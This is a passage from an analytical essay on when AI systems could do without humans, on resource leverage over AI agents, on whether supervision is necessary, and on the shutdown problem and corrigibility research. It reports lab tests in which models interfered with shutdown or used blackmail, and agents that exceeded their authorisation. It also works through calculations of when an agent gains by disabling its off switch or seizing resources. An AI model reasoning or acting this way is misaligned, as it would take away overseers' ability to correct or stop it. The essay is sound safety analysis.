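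At first, such a population might grow just by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later it would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and construct buildings and power stations. It would also have to cope with shortages, pollution from its own industry, and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the robots, factories and power stations would have closure, because each would help maintain the others.

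Whether an AI population is self-sufficient depends on what people have built as well as what AI could do in principle. If an AI could run a power station but people still did the job, the population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it to be short, because companies will want to automate their own production as soon as they can. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She also expects a period in which AI does most of the work and nobody knows whether it could replace the remaining people.

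On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Cotra described how this might happen. She said that AI would probably beat the best human experts at everything a person can do remotely on a computer in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots. Within perhaps a year or two, the robots could run the chip factories, do the repairs and gather the raw materials.

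Cotra's definition is useful because it describes something an AI would need before it could survive human extinction. But she warns against treating it as the point where danger starts, because she thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while they still depended on people for important physical work.

### Robots, tacit knowledge and supply chains

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about driverless cars and delivery robots, thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

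His view rests largely on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he watched small robots deliver lunches on a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, and the company behind them has grown a lot since, but they are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis now work, but the company will need years to replace most human drivers.

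Humanoid robots are harder to build. Lee doubts that their hands come close to human ones, which have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs much more useful.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra asked whether one could simply extrapolate once production of adequate robots was doubling every year. At that rate, output starting at 10,000 a year, roughly her figure for today's humanoids, would take a little over 13 years to reach 100 million a year. Her ten-year forecast therefore requires faster growth, fewer robots or some other route. Robots that build robots could speed up production, but Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*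 predicts that this will matter only after many capable robots are already at work.

Lee is especially worried about repair. A robot isn't much use if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A simple condition shows why this matters. Let L be the number of years a robot lasts. Let b be the number of new robots a year that the industry can make per existing robot, after the robots have also kept the mines, chip factories and power stations going. The robots can maintain their numbers only if

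b × L ≥ 1.

If robots last ten years, the industry needs to make one new robot a year for every ten existing ones. If they last a week, it needs to make 52 a year for each existing one. Repairs increase L but also take up robots' time, which reduces b.

Even perfect robots would need to know what to do. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the workers' knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know that a particular machine needs unusual settings. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such tasks because automating them is profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

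Her answers are more convincing for chip factories than for their suppliers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that there may be much less incentive to automate the many small trades further up the supply chain. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these remaining tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once.

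*The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests a way to study the whole supply chain. Governments publish tables of how much each industry buys from every other, which can be used to calculate how fast an economy's machines could reproduce themselves if labour were automated. This method includes suppliers that might otherwise be forgotten, but by assuming automated labour, it leaves out the problem that Lee considers hardest.

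An advanced AI might also avoid most of the chain by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do. Cotra finds it hard to rule this out, while Lee thinks it might take decades. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's prediction that such technology could arrive a year or two after superhuman AI, and calls for more careful thinking about the steps in between. Until someone explains those steps, this route makes the forecast more uncertain but doesn't justify much confidence in an early date.

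Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds, such as the number and quality of humanoid robots that factories produce. Cotra would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robotic hand for 100 million dollars, since that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or profit. If general-purpose robots made no progress in the next few years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would focus mostly on cost and ease of repair. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong.

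If specialised machines took over more and more of a chip factory's work while few companies bought humanoid robots, Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would see it as a sign that people will keep the last few per cent of the work, because hiring someone to carry parts to a fixed robot is cheaper than building a robot that can walk.

Lee has the better evidence on how fast physical industries change, since delivery robots and driverless taxis faced the same problems with manufacturing, repairs and small profit margins. But neither was developed with the help of AI that could do an engineer's work better than any engineer, so his examples are weaker evidence about the 2030s if Cotra is right about the software.

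The argument that AI's dependence on people protects them rests more on how many people AI still needs than on when it will need none. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, but nobody has counted. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of people whom it had coerced or who had joined it willingly. Lee doubts that a few thousand people would ever be enough, because they would have to be in so many places. But he accepts that an AI could direct willing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them.

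### A motive to gain resources and a means of control

The need for resources can make AI agents more dangerous. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, an idea now called instrumental convergence. An agent that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to win at chess can both use more computing power, and neither will succeed if somebody switches it off first. Both therefore have reason to seek power and survival, even if they don't value either for its own sake.

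The argument applies only if more resources would help with the goal and are worth the effort of getting them. An agent that has to rename ten files gains nothing from a second data centre, but an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, could always use more resources.

Arbel and colleagues start from the same need but are more hopeful. They argue, in what they call the "resource constraint thesis", that an agent needs resources to pursue any goal, and computing power to run at all, so whoever controls its resources has leverage over what it does. They propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people own and AI agents run. It would hold money, goods and computing power, and a digital certificate would tie each of the agents' actions to the company.

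Suppose the agents of an A-corp manage a warehouse and cheat a supplier. A court orders the company to pay damages, which leaves it less money for stock and computing. If the agents can foresee this, they have a reason not to cheat, even if they feel no fear and don't care about the law. An agent that copied its weights to a secret server would also need computing power there. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers to prefer registered A-corps because they can enforce contracts with them. They think that voluntary registration won't be enough and that the law will eventually have to require it.

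Whether this leverage works depends on the agent's alternatives. Let A be how much of its goal the agent can achieve with the resources it holds lawfully. Let G be how much it could achieve if it seized more, and p the probability that the attempt succeeds. If it loses everything when the attempt fails, it does better to obey the law as long as

A > p × G.

Suppose A is 10. If a successful fraud would raise this to 20, the agent should stay honest unless its chance of success is above 50%. If it could get 1,000 by taking over a large part of the economy, a chance above 1% makes the attempt worthwhile. Fines that deter an agent from small crimes can therefore fail to deter it from a very large one. Arbel and colleagues list catastrophic one-shot harms among the challenges for their proposal.

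Giving the agent more to lose doesn't always make it more likely to obey. Suppose its owners double its budget, which raises A from 10 to 20, but the extra money also raises its chance of a successful takeover from 0.5% to 3%. Then p × G rises from 5 to 30. It was below A and now exceeds it, so the agent now has good reason to disobey.

Leverage should therefore outweigh the motive to gain resources while an agent has continuing goals and can get resources only from suppliers who would notice misconduct and cut the agent off. An agent whose model needs 21 expensive chips in somebody else's data centre is roughly in that position, but a small model that runs on a laptop is not, nor is an agent that can break into other people's computers. The motive to gain resources should dominate when an agent can steal them, buy them under a false name or persuade one supplier to ignore what the others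 have agreed.

Both effects can also occur in the same agent. It might obey every law while it depends on others, and use its profits to buy generators, robots and a stake in a chip factory. Each purchase could be legal, and a court could still order the agent to hand over what it bought. But if the machines became self-sufficient, cutting off supplies would no longer work, and someone would have to take the generators by force.

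## Whether supervision is a constraint an AI must have

People can restrict an AI agent through the supplies it needs, or directly, by limiting its permissions, reviewing its work or switching it off. Some military researchers argue that no machine ever operates entirely without people. If that is true of machines in general, AI will always be under some supervision. But it may be true only of the machines that armies and companies have chosen to build so far, in which case supervision could end.

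### The claim that full autonomy is a myth

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, made an influential version of the claim in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It wrote that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and that the software itself limits what the computer may decide. The board was responding to some military leaders who heard the word "autonomy" and pictured computers taking uncontrolled action. It thought this was one reason the armed forces made too little use of automation. It also wanted the department to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy". A drone has no single level, for example, if it flies a planned route by itself while a person aims its camera.

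*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) developed the board's argument. It distinguishes two everyday meanings of "autonomous". One is self-sufficiency, the ability to look after oneself, as when an elderly man can live alone. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as when a region governs itself. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. NASA's early Mars rovers, for instance, could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because a mistake would have been very expensive.

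| | Little freedom from control | Much freedom from control |
|---|---|---|
| Copes badly alone | A burden on its operators | Over-trust: it acts freely in situations it can't handle |
| Copes well alone | Under-reliance: its abilities go unused, as with the rovers | Useful, but hard to work with if people can't tell what it is doing |

"Self-sufficiency" here means coping with a task, whereas Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would have to do much more. It also depends on the task and the setting. A thermostat works well in a house but would fail outdoors in Antarctica. Even a US Navy SEAL, who seems highly autonomous, relies on his team, and the team relies on other units. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that no person or machine is competent in every situation, so "autonomous system" is strictly speaking a misnomer.

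Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. He starts from David Kaber's definition of an autonomous agent as one that can sustain itself in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. Kaber regards a system that lacks any one of these abilities as merely automated. Schraagen finds this too strict. He models his "bounded autonomy" on Simon's bounded rationality, which is rational choice with limited knowledge and time. Schraagen holds that a system is autonomous only within a simplified model of the world, because real environments vary far more than the system can handle.

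One of Schraagen's examples is the Goalkeeper, a gun that defends warships against incoming missiles. Once a sailor switches it on, it finds, tracks and shoots at targets by itself. Operators decide beforehand which speeds and angles of approach count as a threat, and the gun will also destroy a friendly object that fits the description. Schraagen calls what the gun does by itself "platform autonomy". People keep what he calls "mission autonomy", the choice of the gun's task and limits. He concludes that bounded autonomy makes human control possible.

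The philosopher Linda Eggert objects that controlling a weapon before its activation doesn't remove the need to control it afterwards. Someone may program a weapon to attack enemy soldiers, and the weapon may later select one person rather than another for reasons nobody understands. Schraagen answers that such a weapon can't have been tested properly and that commanders would not accept it. But he warns that test conditions often differ from those in the field, so a weapon could pass its tests and still behave in ways its operators didn't expect.

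His analogy with Simon also combines two kinds of bound. Simon's bounds come from the limits of the human mind, and nobody imposed them as a means of control. A weapon that can't tell a tank from a tractor in fog has a bound of this kind, which makes it less reliable without giving anyone control over it. An order to fire only inside a certain zone is the other kind, and it gives someone control only if the weapon follows it. A system's limited abilities are therefore no evidence that people can control it.

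### Necessary or only usual?

The board's statement was a reasonable description of the military systems of 2012, but it is less convincing as a rule about all machines. Schraagen himself mentions the Harpy, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it detects the right type of radar and then dives into it, with no human control after launch. The Morris worm spread without any supervisor. Distance can also rule out supervision when it matters. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop a rover that has begun to slide down a slope.

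A designer who has lost contact with a machine can't supervise it, because they can't watch, correct or stop it. Defenders of the claim could answer that people designed all these machines and chose to release them. That is true, but people also design landmines and leave them in the ground unsupervised, so designing and releasing a machine doesn't amount to supervising it.

The argument that everyone relies on others has a similar weakness, because relying on someone is different from being under their authority. A baker relies on a miller for flour but doesn't take orders from him.

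Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates two powers that people can have over an agent. A mandate authorises the agent to act on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. Ownership includes the power to shut the agent down. Suppose a travel company uses a booking agent that a software firm runs. The travel company can withdraw the agent's authority to make bookings, but only the software firm can switch the agent off. On Ferreira's account, an agent without a mandate is autonomous but still has an owner.

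However, that follows from how Ferreira describes the role of owner, and it doesn't guarantee that somebody always fills it. He also says accountability requires an identifiable owner who can actually shut the agent down. This requirement makes sense because an agent could exist without such an owner. Supervision is usual and often wise, but an agent can exist without it.

### Needing help and being held back

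Human involvement can mean that an agent needs help to succeed or that people prevent it from acting. One can tell which by asking what would happen if the people left. An agent that needed their help would get stuck or do worse work, while one they had been holding back would do more.

Developers' figures suggest that AI agents still need a lot of help with research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. In the same month, Anthropic said its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both companies assessed their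 own systems, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that succeeded. If 60 out of 100 tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 30 did so without intervention. The percentage also doesn't show how often people rescued agents that were stuck, which is help the agents themselves needed, and how often they stopped agents that were doing something they shouldn't, which is not.

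Agents that need help can still exceed their permissions. The Associated Press and Reuters reported that in 2026 AI agents acted outside their authorisation, and developers paused training or withheld a release. An agent that cannot finish a long research project alone may still be able to do damage alone, because the two require different skills.

Agents will probably need less human help as they improve, without anyone deciding that they should. But a rule that requires agents to get permission stays in place until someone lifts it or an agent gets around it. So a high rate of human intervention today is weak evidence that people will be able to restrict agents later.

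### Two inferences that fail

The fact that all agents are constrained doesn't show that AI can be kept under supervision, because the limits every agent has are different in kind from the restrictions people impose. For example, a prisoner can't outrun light or live without food, but she may still be able to pick the lock of her cell.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) sets out three conditions, at least one of which would have to hold for a superintelligent agent to accept correction and shutdown. The agent might value accepting them, but giving it that value is part of the original alignment problem. Its design might make the controls impossible to get round however intelligent it was, but nobody has shown how to build such a design. Or it might be unable to get round them. All agents have limits, which seems to support this last possibility but doesn't show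 that an agent lacks the particular ability it would need. Examining the controls and the agent's abilities would provide better evidence.

A more specific argument can succeed. A program running on a computer with no network connection can't send an email if no person or device carries messages for it. This conclusion depends on facts about one computer and holds only while they remain true.

The fact that all agents are constrained doesn't mean that restricting an AI takes nothing from it. That inference also confuses different kinds of constraint. In a 1958 lecture, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without interference from others. He pointed out that someone who can't jump ten feet into the air isn't being coerced. If somebody locks a person in a room, she loses some of her negative liberty, even though gravity already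 limited where she could go.

A restriction can take options from an agent that already has other limits. An agent barred from using the internet, for example, may finish its work more slowly or not at all. That is a loss to the people who wanted the work done. Whether it is also a loss to the agent depends on whether anything can be good or bad for it. Someone who thinks that nothing matters to a language model can argue that restrictions don't harm it, but that argument rests on a claim about language models, not on the limits that all agents share.

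Rules that an agent sets for itself are a harder case. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes restricted him, but they were also part of his own plan. Philosophers in the tradition of Rousseau and Kant hold that following a law one has given oneself is a form of freedom. *Cognitive Comparability* similarly suggests that a capable agent might accept correction through its own reasoning, because keeping people's trust benefits it in a world it shares with them. The agent would then lose little by its own standards in accepting the restriction.

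If an agent that agrees to supervision can also end it, the supervision lasts only while the agent continues to agree. Ulysses told his crew to ignore him if he begged them to untie him, and the ropes held him because the crew obeyed that earlier order. It can also be unclear whether a rule is the agent's own or its developers'. Developers can train a model to say that it endorses its restrictions, so its saying so doesn't show that it arrived at them by its own reasoning. Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers can excuse coercion by claiming to know what people's "real" selves want. A developer who had trained a system to agree could easily make the same mistake.

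### Must an intelligent agent resist control?

The science journalist Andréa Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that autonomy "inherently resists containment and control". She develops the case in a master's thesis with the same title, which appeared under the name Giuffrida (2026). Her main premises are:

1. An intelligent system can generate and pursue goals beyond those it started with.
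2. A system that does so directs itself, so it is autonomous at least to some degree.
3. Autonomous systems inherently resist containment and control.

She infers that people can't rely on controlling a system more intelligent than they are. She thinks people should instead negotiate with it and offer incentives that make cooperation its best choice.

In her thesis, Giuffrida treats the link between intelligence and autonomy as true by definition. As evidence of resistance, she cites laboratory tests in which models interfered with a shutdown mechanism or resorted to blackmail. She also considers reports that ball lightning behaves like a hunting animal as possible evidence that cognition exists outside life and machines. She calls those reports speculative, and says the same of her claims about how people could live safely with a superintelligence.

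A definition of intelligence can't tell us how a machine will behave when somebody tries to stop it. The laboratory tests show that some models resist in some situations, but not that resistance is inherent to intelligence. In Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, three of the eight models obeyed an order that took them through deadly poison in every trial, although the trials were few and the danger was simulated.

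The weakest step is from the second premise to the third. Giuffrida's thesis itself distinguishes functional autonomy, the capacity for self-directed action, from negative liberty. A system can have functional autonomy without seeking negative liberty. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a trip to Rome, and it decides by itself to compare flights, check the weather and look for a hotel near the station. If the traveller then cancels the trip, the agent can drop these subgoals, because it adopted them only for the trip. An employee who plans her own work can likewise stop when her manager ends the project.

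Morris also draws on Stuart Kauffman's account of living cells, in which constraints help to produce one another. She thinks AI systems have a similar organisation because they continually update their internal representations. But most language models keep the same weights during use, and those weights don't help build or repair the chips they run on. Even a system that did maintain itself might accept some kinds of correction, as a patient accepts surgery.

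### When a goal gives a reason to resist

A better argument for Morris's conclusion starts from instrumental convergence. An agent can't pursue its goal once somebody switches it off, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) accepts that even harmless goals can lead an agent to resist shutdown for this reason. "Corrigible" is the usual term for a system that stays open to correction, shutdown and modification.

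Consider an agent that earns one point for every hour it works and plans to work for 100 hours. There is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button after 10 hours. The agent can disable the button, which costs it 5 points. If it leaves the button alone, it expects

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 points.

If the agent disables the button, it gets 100 − 5 = 95 points, so an agent that only maximizes points will disable it. If the same agent counts only the first 12 hours, it expects 11 points from leaving the button alone and 7 from disabling it, so it has no reason to interfere.

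*The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises three theorems that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved about this problem. They show that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent someone from pressing the button, or to cause someone to press it, even to their own detriment. Patience, one of the qualities that make an agent useful, can strengthen this incentive, as in the example.

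Several proposals try to remove an AI's incentive to disable its off switch. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot wants what its owner wants but is unsure what that is. If its plan is equally likely to be worth 6 or −10 to the owner, going ahead is worth −2 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. But the owner knows which value is right. If the robot lets her decide, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, which is worth 3 on average, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone.

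*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this result gets weaker if the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational. If the robot is certain that its plan is worth 6 but expects the owner to stop it by mistake one time in five, leaving the decision to her is worth only 4.8, so by its own estimate it would do better to bypass the switch.

Thornley proposes an agent that doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal. Between two runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more points, but it has no preference between a short run and a long one. Such an agent would not give up 5 points to disable its shutdown button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown and updates. Vincent Conitzer suggests building an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. Such an agent might misbehave to get people to stop it,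 and many definitions of corrigibility, including the one in *Core Safety Values*, exclude agents that seek their own shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that exclusion, because it doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. It also requires less than full corrigibility. The agent must respect shutdown requests in specified circumstances, but it needn't repair its own broken safety equipment. This limited version may be easier to achieve, though people must decide which circumstances to include.

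If any of these designs works, an agent can generate its own subgoals and still accept correction, so resistance is not inherent in intelligence. But none of them is an established solution for very capable systems. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that most real agents will treat their goals as settled, which would give them a reason to resist. Paul Christiano has argued, more hopefully, that training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could produce agents that stay corrigible. Researchers can't settle this disagreement with theorems, because it is about what training produces.

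*The Law of Stop* concludes that if nobody can guarantee that an agent will accept a stop, people should also use permissions and outside controls that don't depend on its cooperation. Morris thinks this kind of control provokes resistance. She could be right about some agents, but outside controls are most useful for agents that might resist.

Morris's alternative, negotiation, works only if each side has something the other wants and can't easily take. She expects an AI that produced its own energy to be less aggressive, much as plants don't hunt, and she would design AI for self-sufficiency. But an AI that needed nothing from people would have less reason to bargain with them. Self-sufficient agents can still compete for resources, as Morris acknowledges trees do for light, and the stronger one can take what it needs without negotiating.

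The thesis suggests that human experience could give people something to bargain with. An AI could never verify that it had copied what people know from experience, so it would have a reason to preserve them. This might be a reason to keep some people alive, but hardly to keep all of them or leave them free. The thesis also warns that an AI concerned with the stability of the whole might sacrifice individuals. Offering incentives may still help while people can enforce an agreement, but it then works alongside control and can't replace it.

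### Bounded alignment

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, likewise thinks total control is impossible, but he wants to adjust what people expect of AI. Borrowing Simon's idea, he calls an AI agent boundedly aligned if its behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily ideal, to almost everyone it affects. He thinks we should expect no more of artificial general intelligence than of well-behaved people and trained animals.

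Minai bases this on a conflict between two sets of qualities. People want an agent to be obedient, honest and transparent, but also to be creative, act without constant guidance and keep learning. He argues that even a robot waiter would need the second set, since customers do unexpected things and nobody could write instructions for all of them. But imagination and flexible planning also enable an agent to deceive and disobey. If it keeps learning for years, it may also lose the good behaviour its makers gave it.

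This is a strong argument against promising perfect safety, but a weaker argument that useful agents must be disobedient, because having an ability is different from being disposed to use it. A surgeon knows how to kill a patient, but that knowledge doesn't make her likely to do it. Minai's point about learning is more serious, because learning could change the disposition itself. Developers can measure how much it changes, and they could also limit how much an agent learns after its release, though this would make it somewhat less useful.

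"Almost always acceptable" may also be too low a standard for software that runs in many copies. If a million copies each take 1,000 actions a day and 99.99% of those actions are acceptable, 100,000 a day are still unacceptable. The standard also sets no limit on how bad the exceptions can be. A trained dog can seriously hurt someone by biting them, but software could harm far more people at once, for example by emptying thousands of bank accounts in an afternoon.

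The comparison with people supports supervision more than Minai's conclusion might suggest. Societies supervise even well-behaved adults rather than relying only on their good character. Banks require two signatures for large payments, hospitals record who opens the drug cupboard, and courts can stop someone who ignores these safeguards. Such measures reduce the harm an employee could do without giving anyone total control over her.
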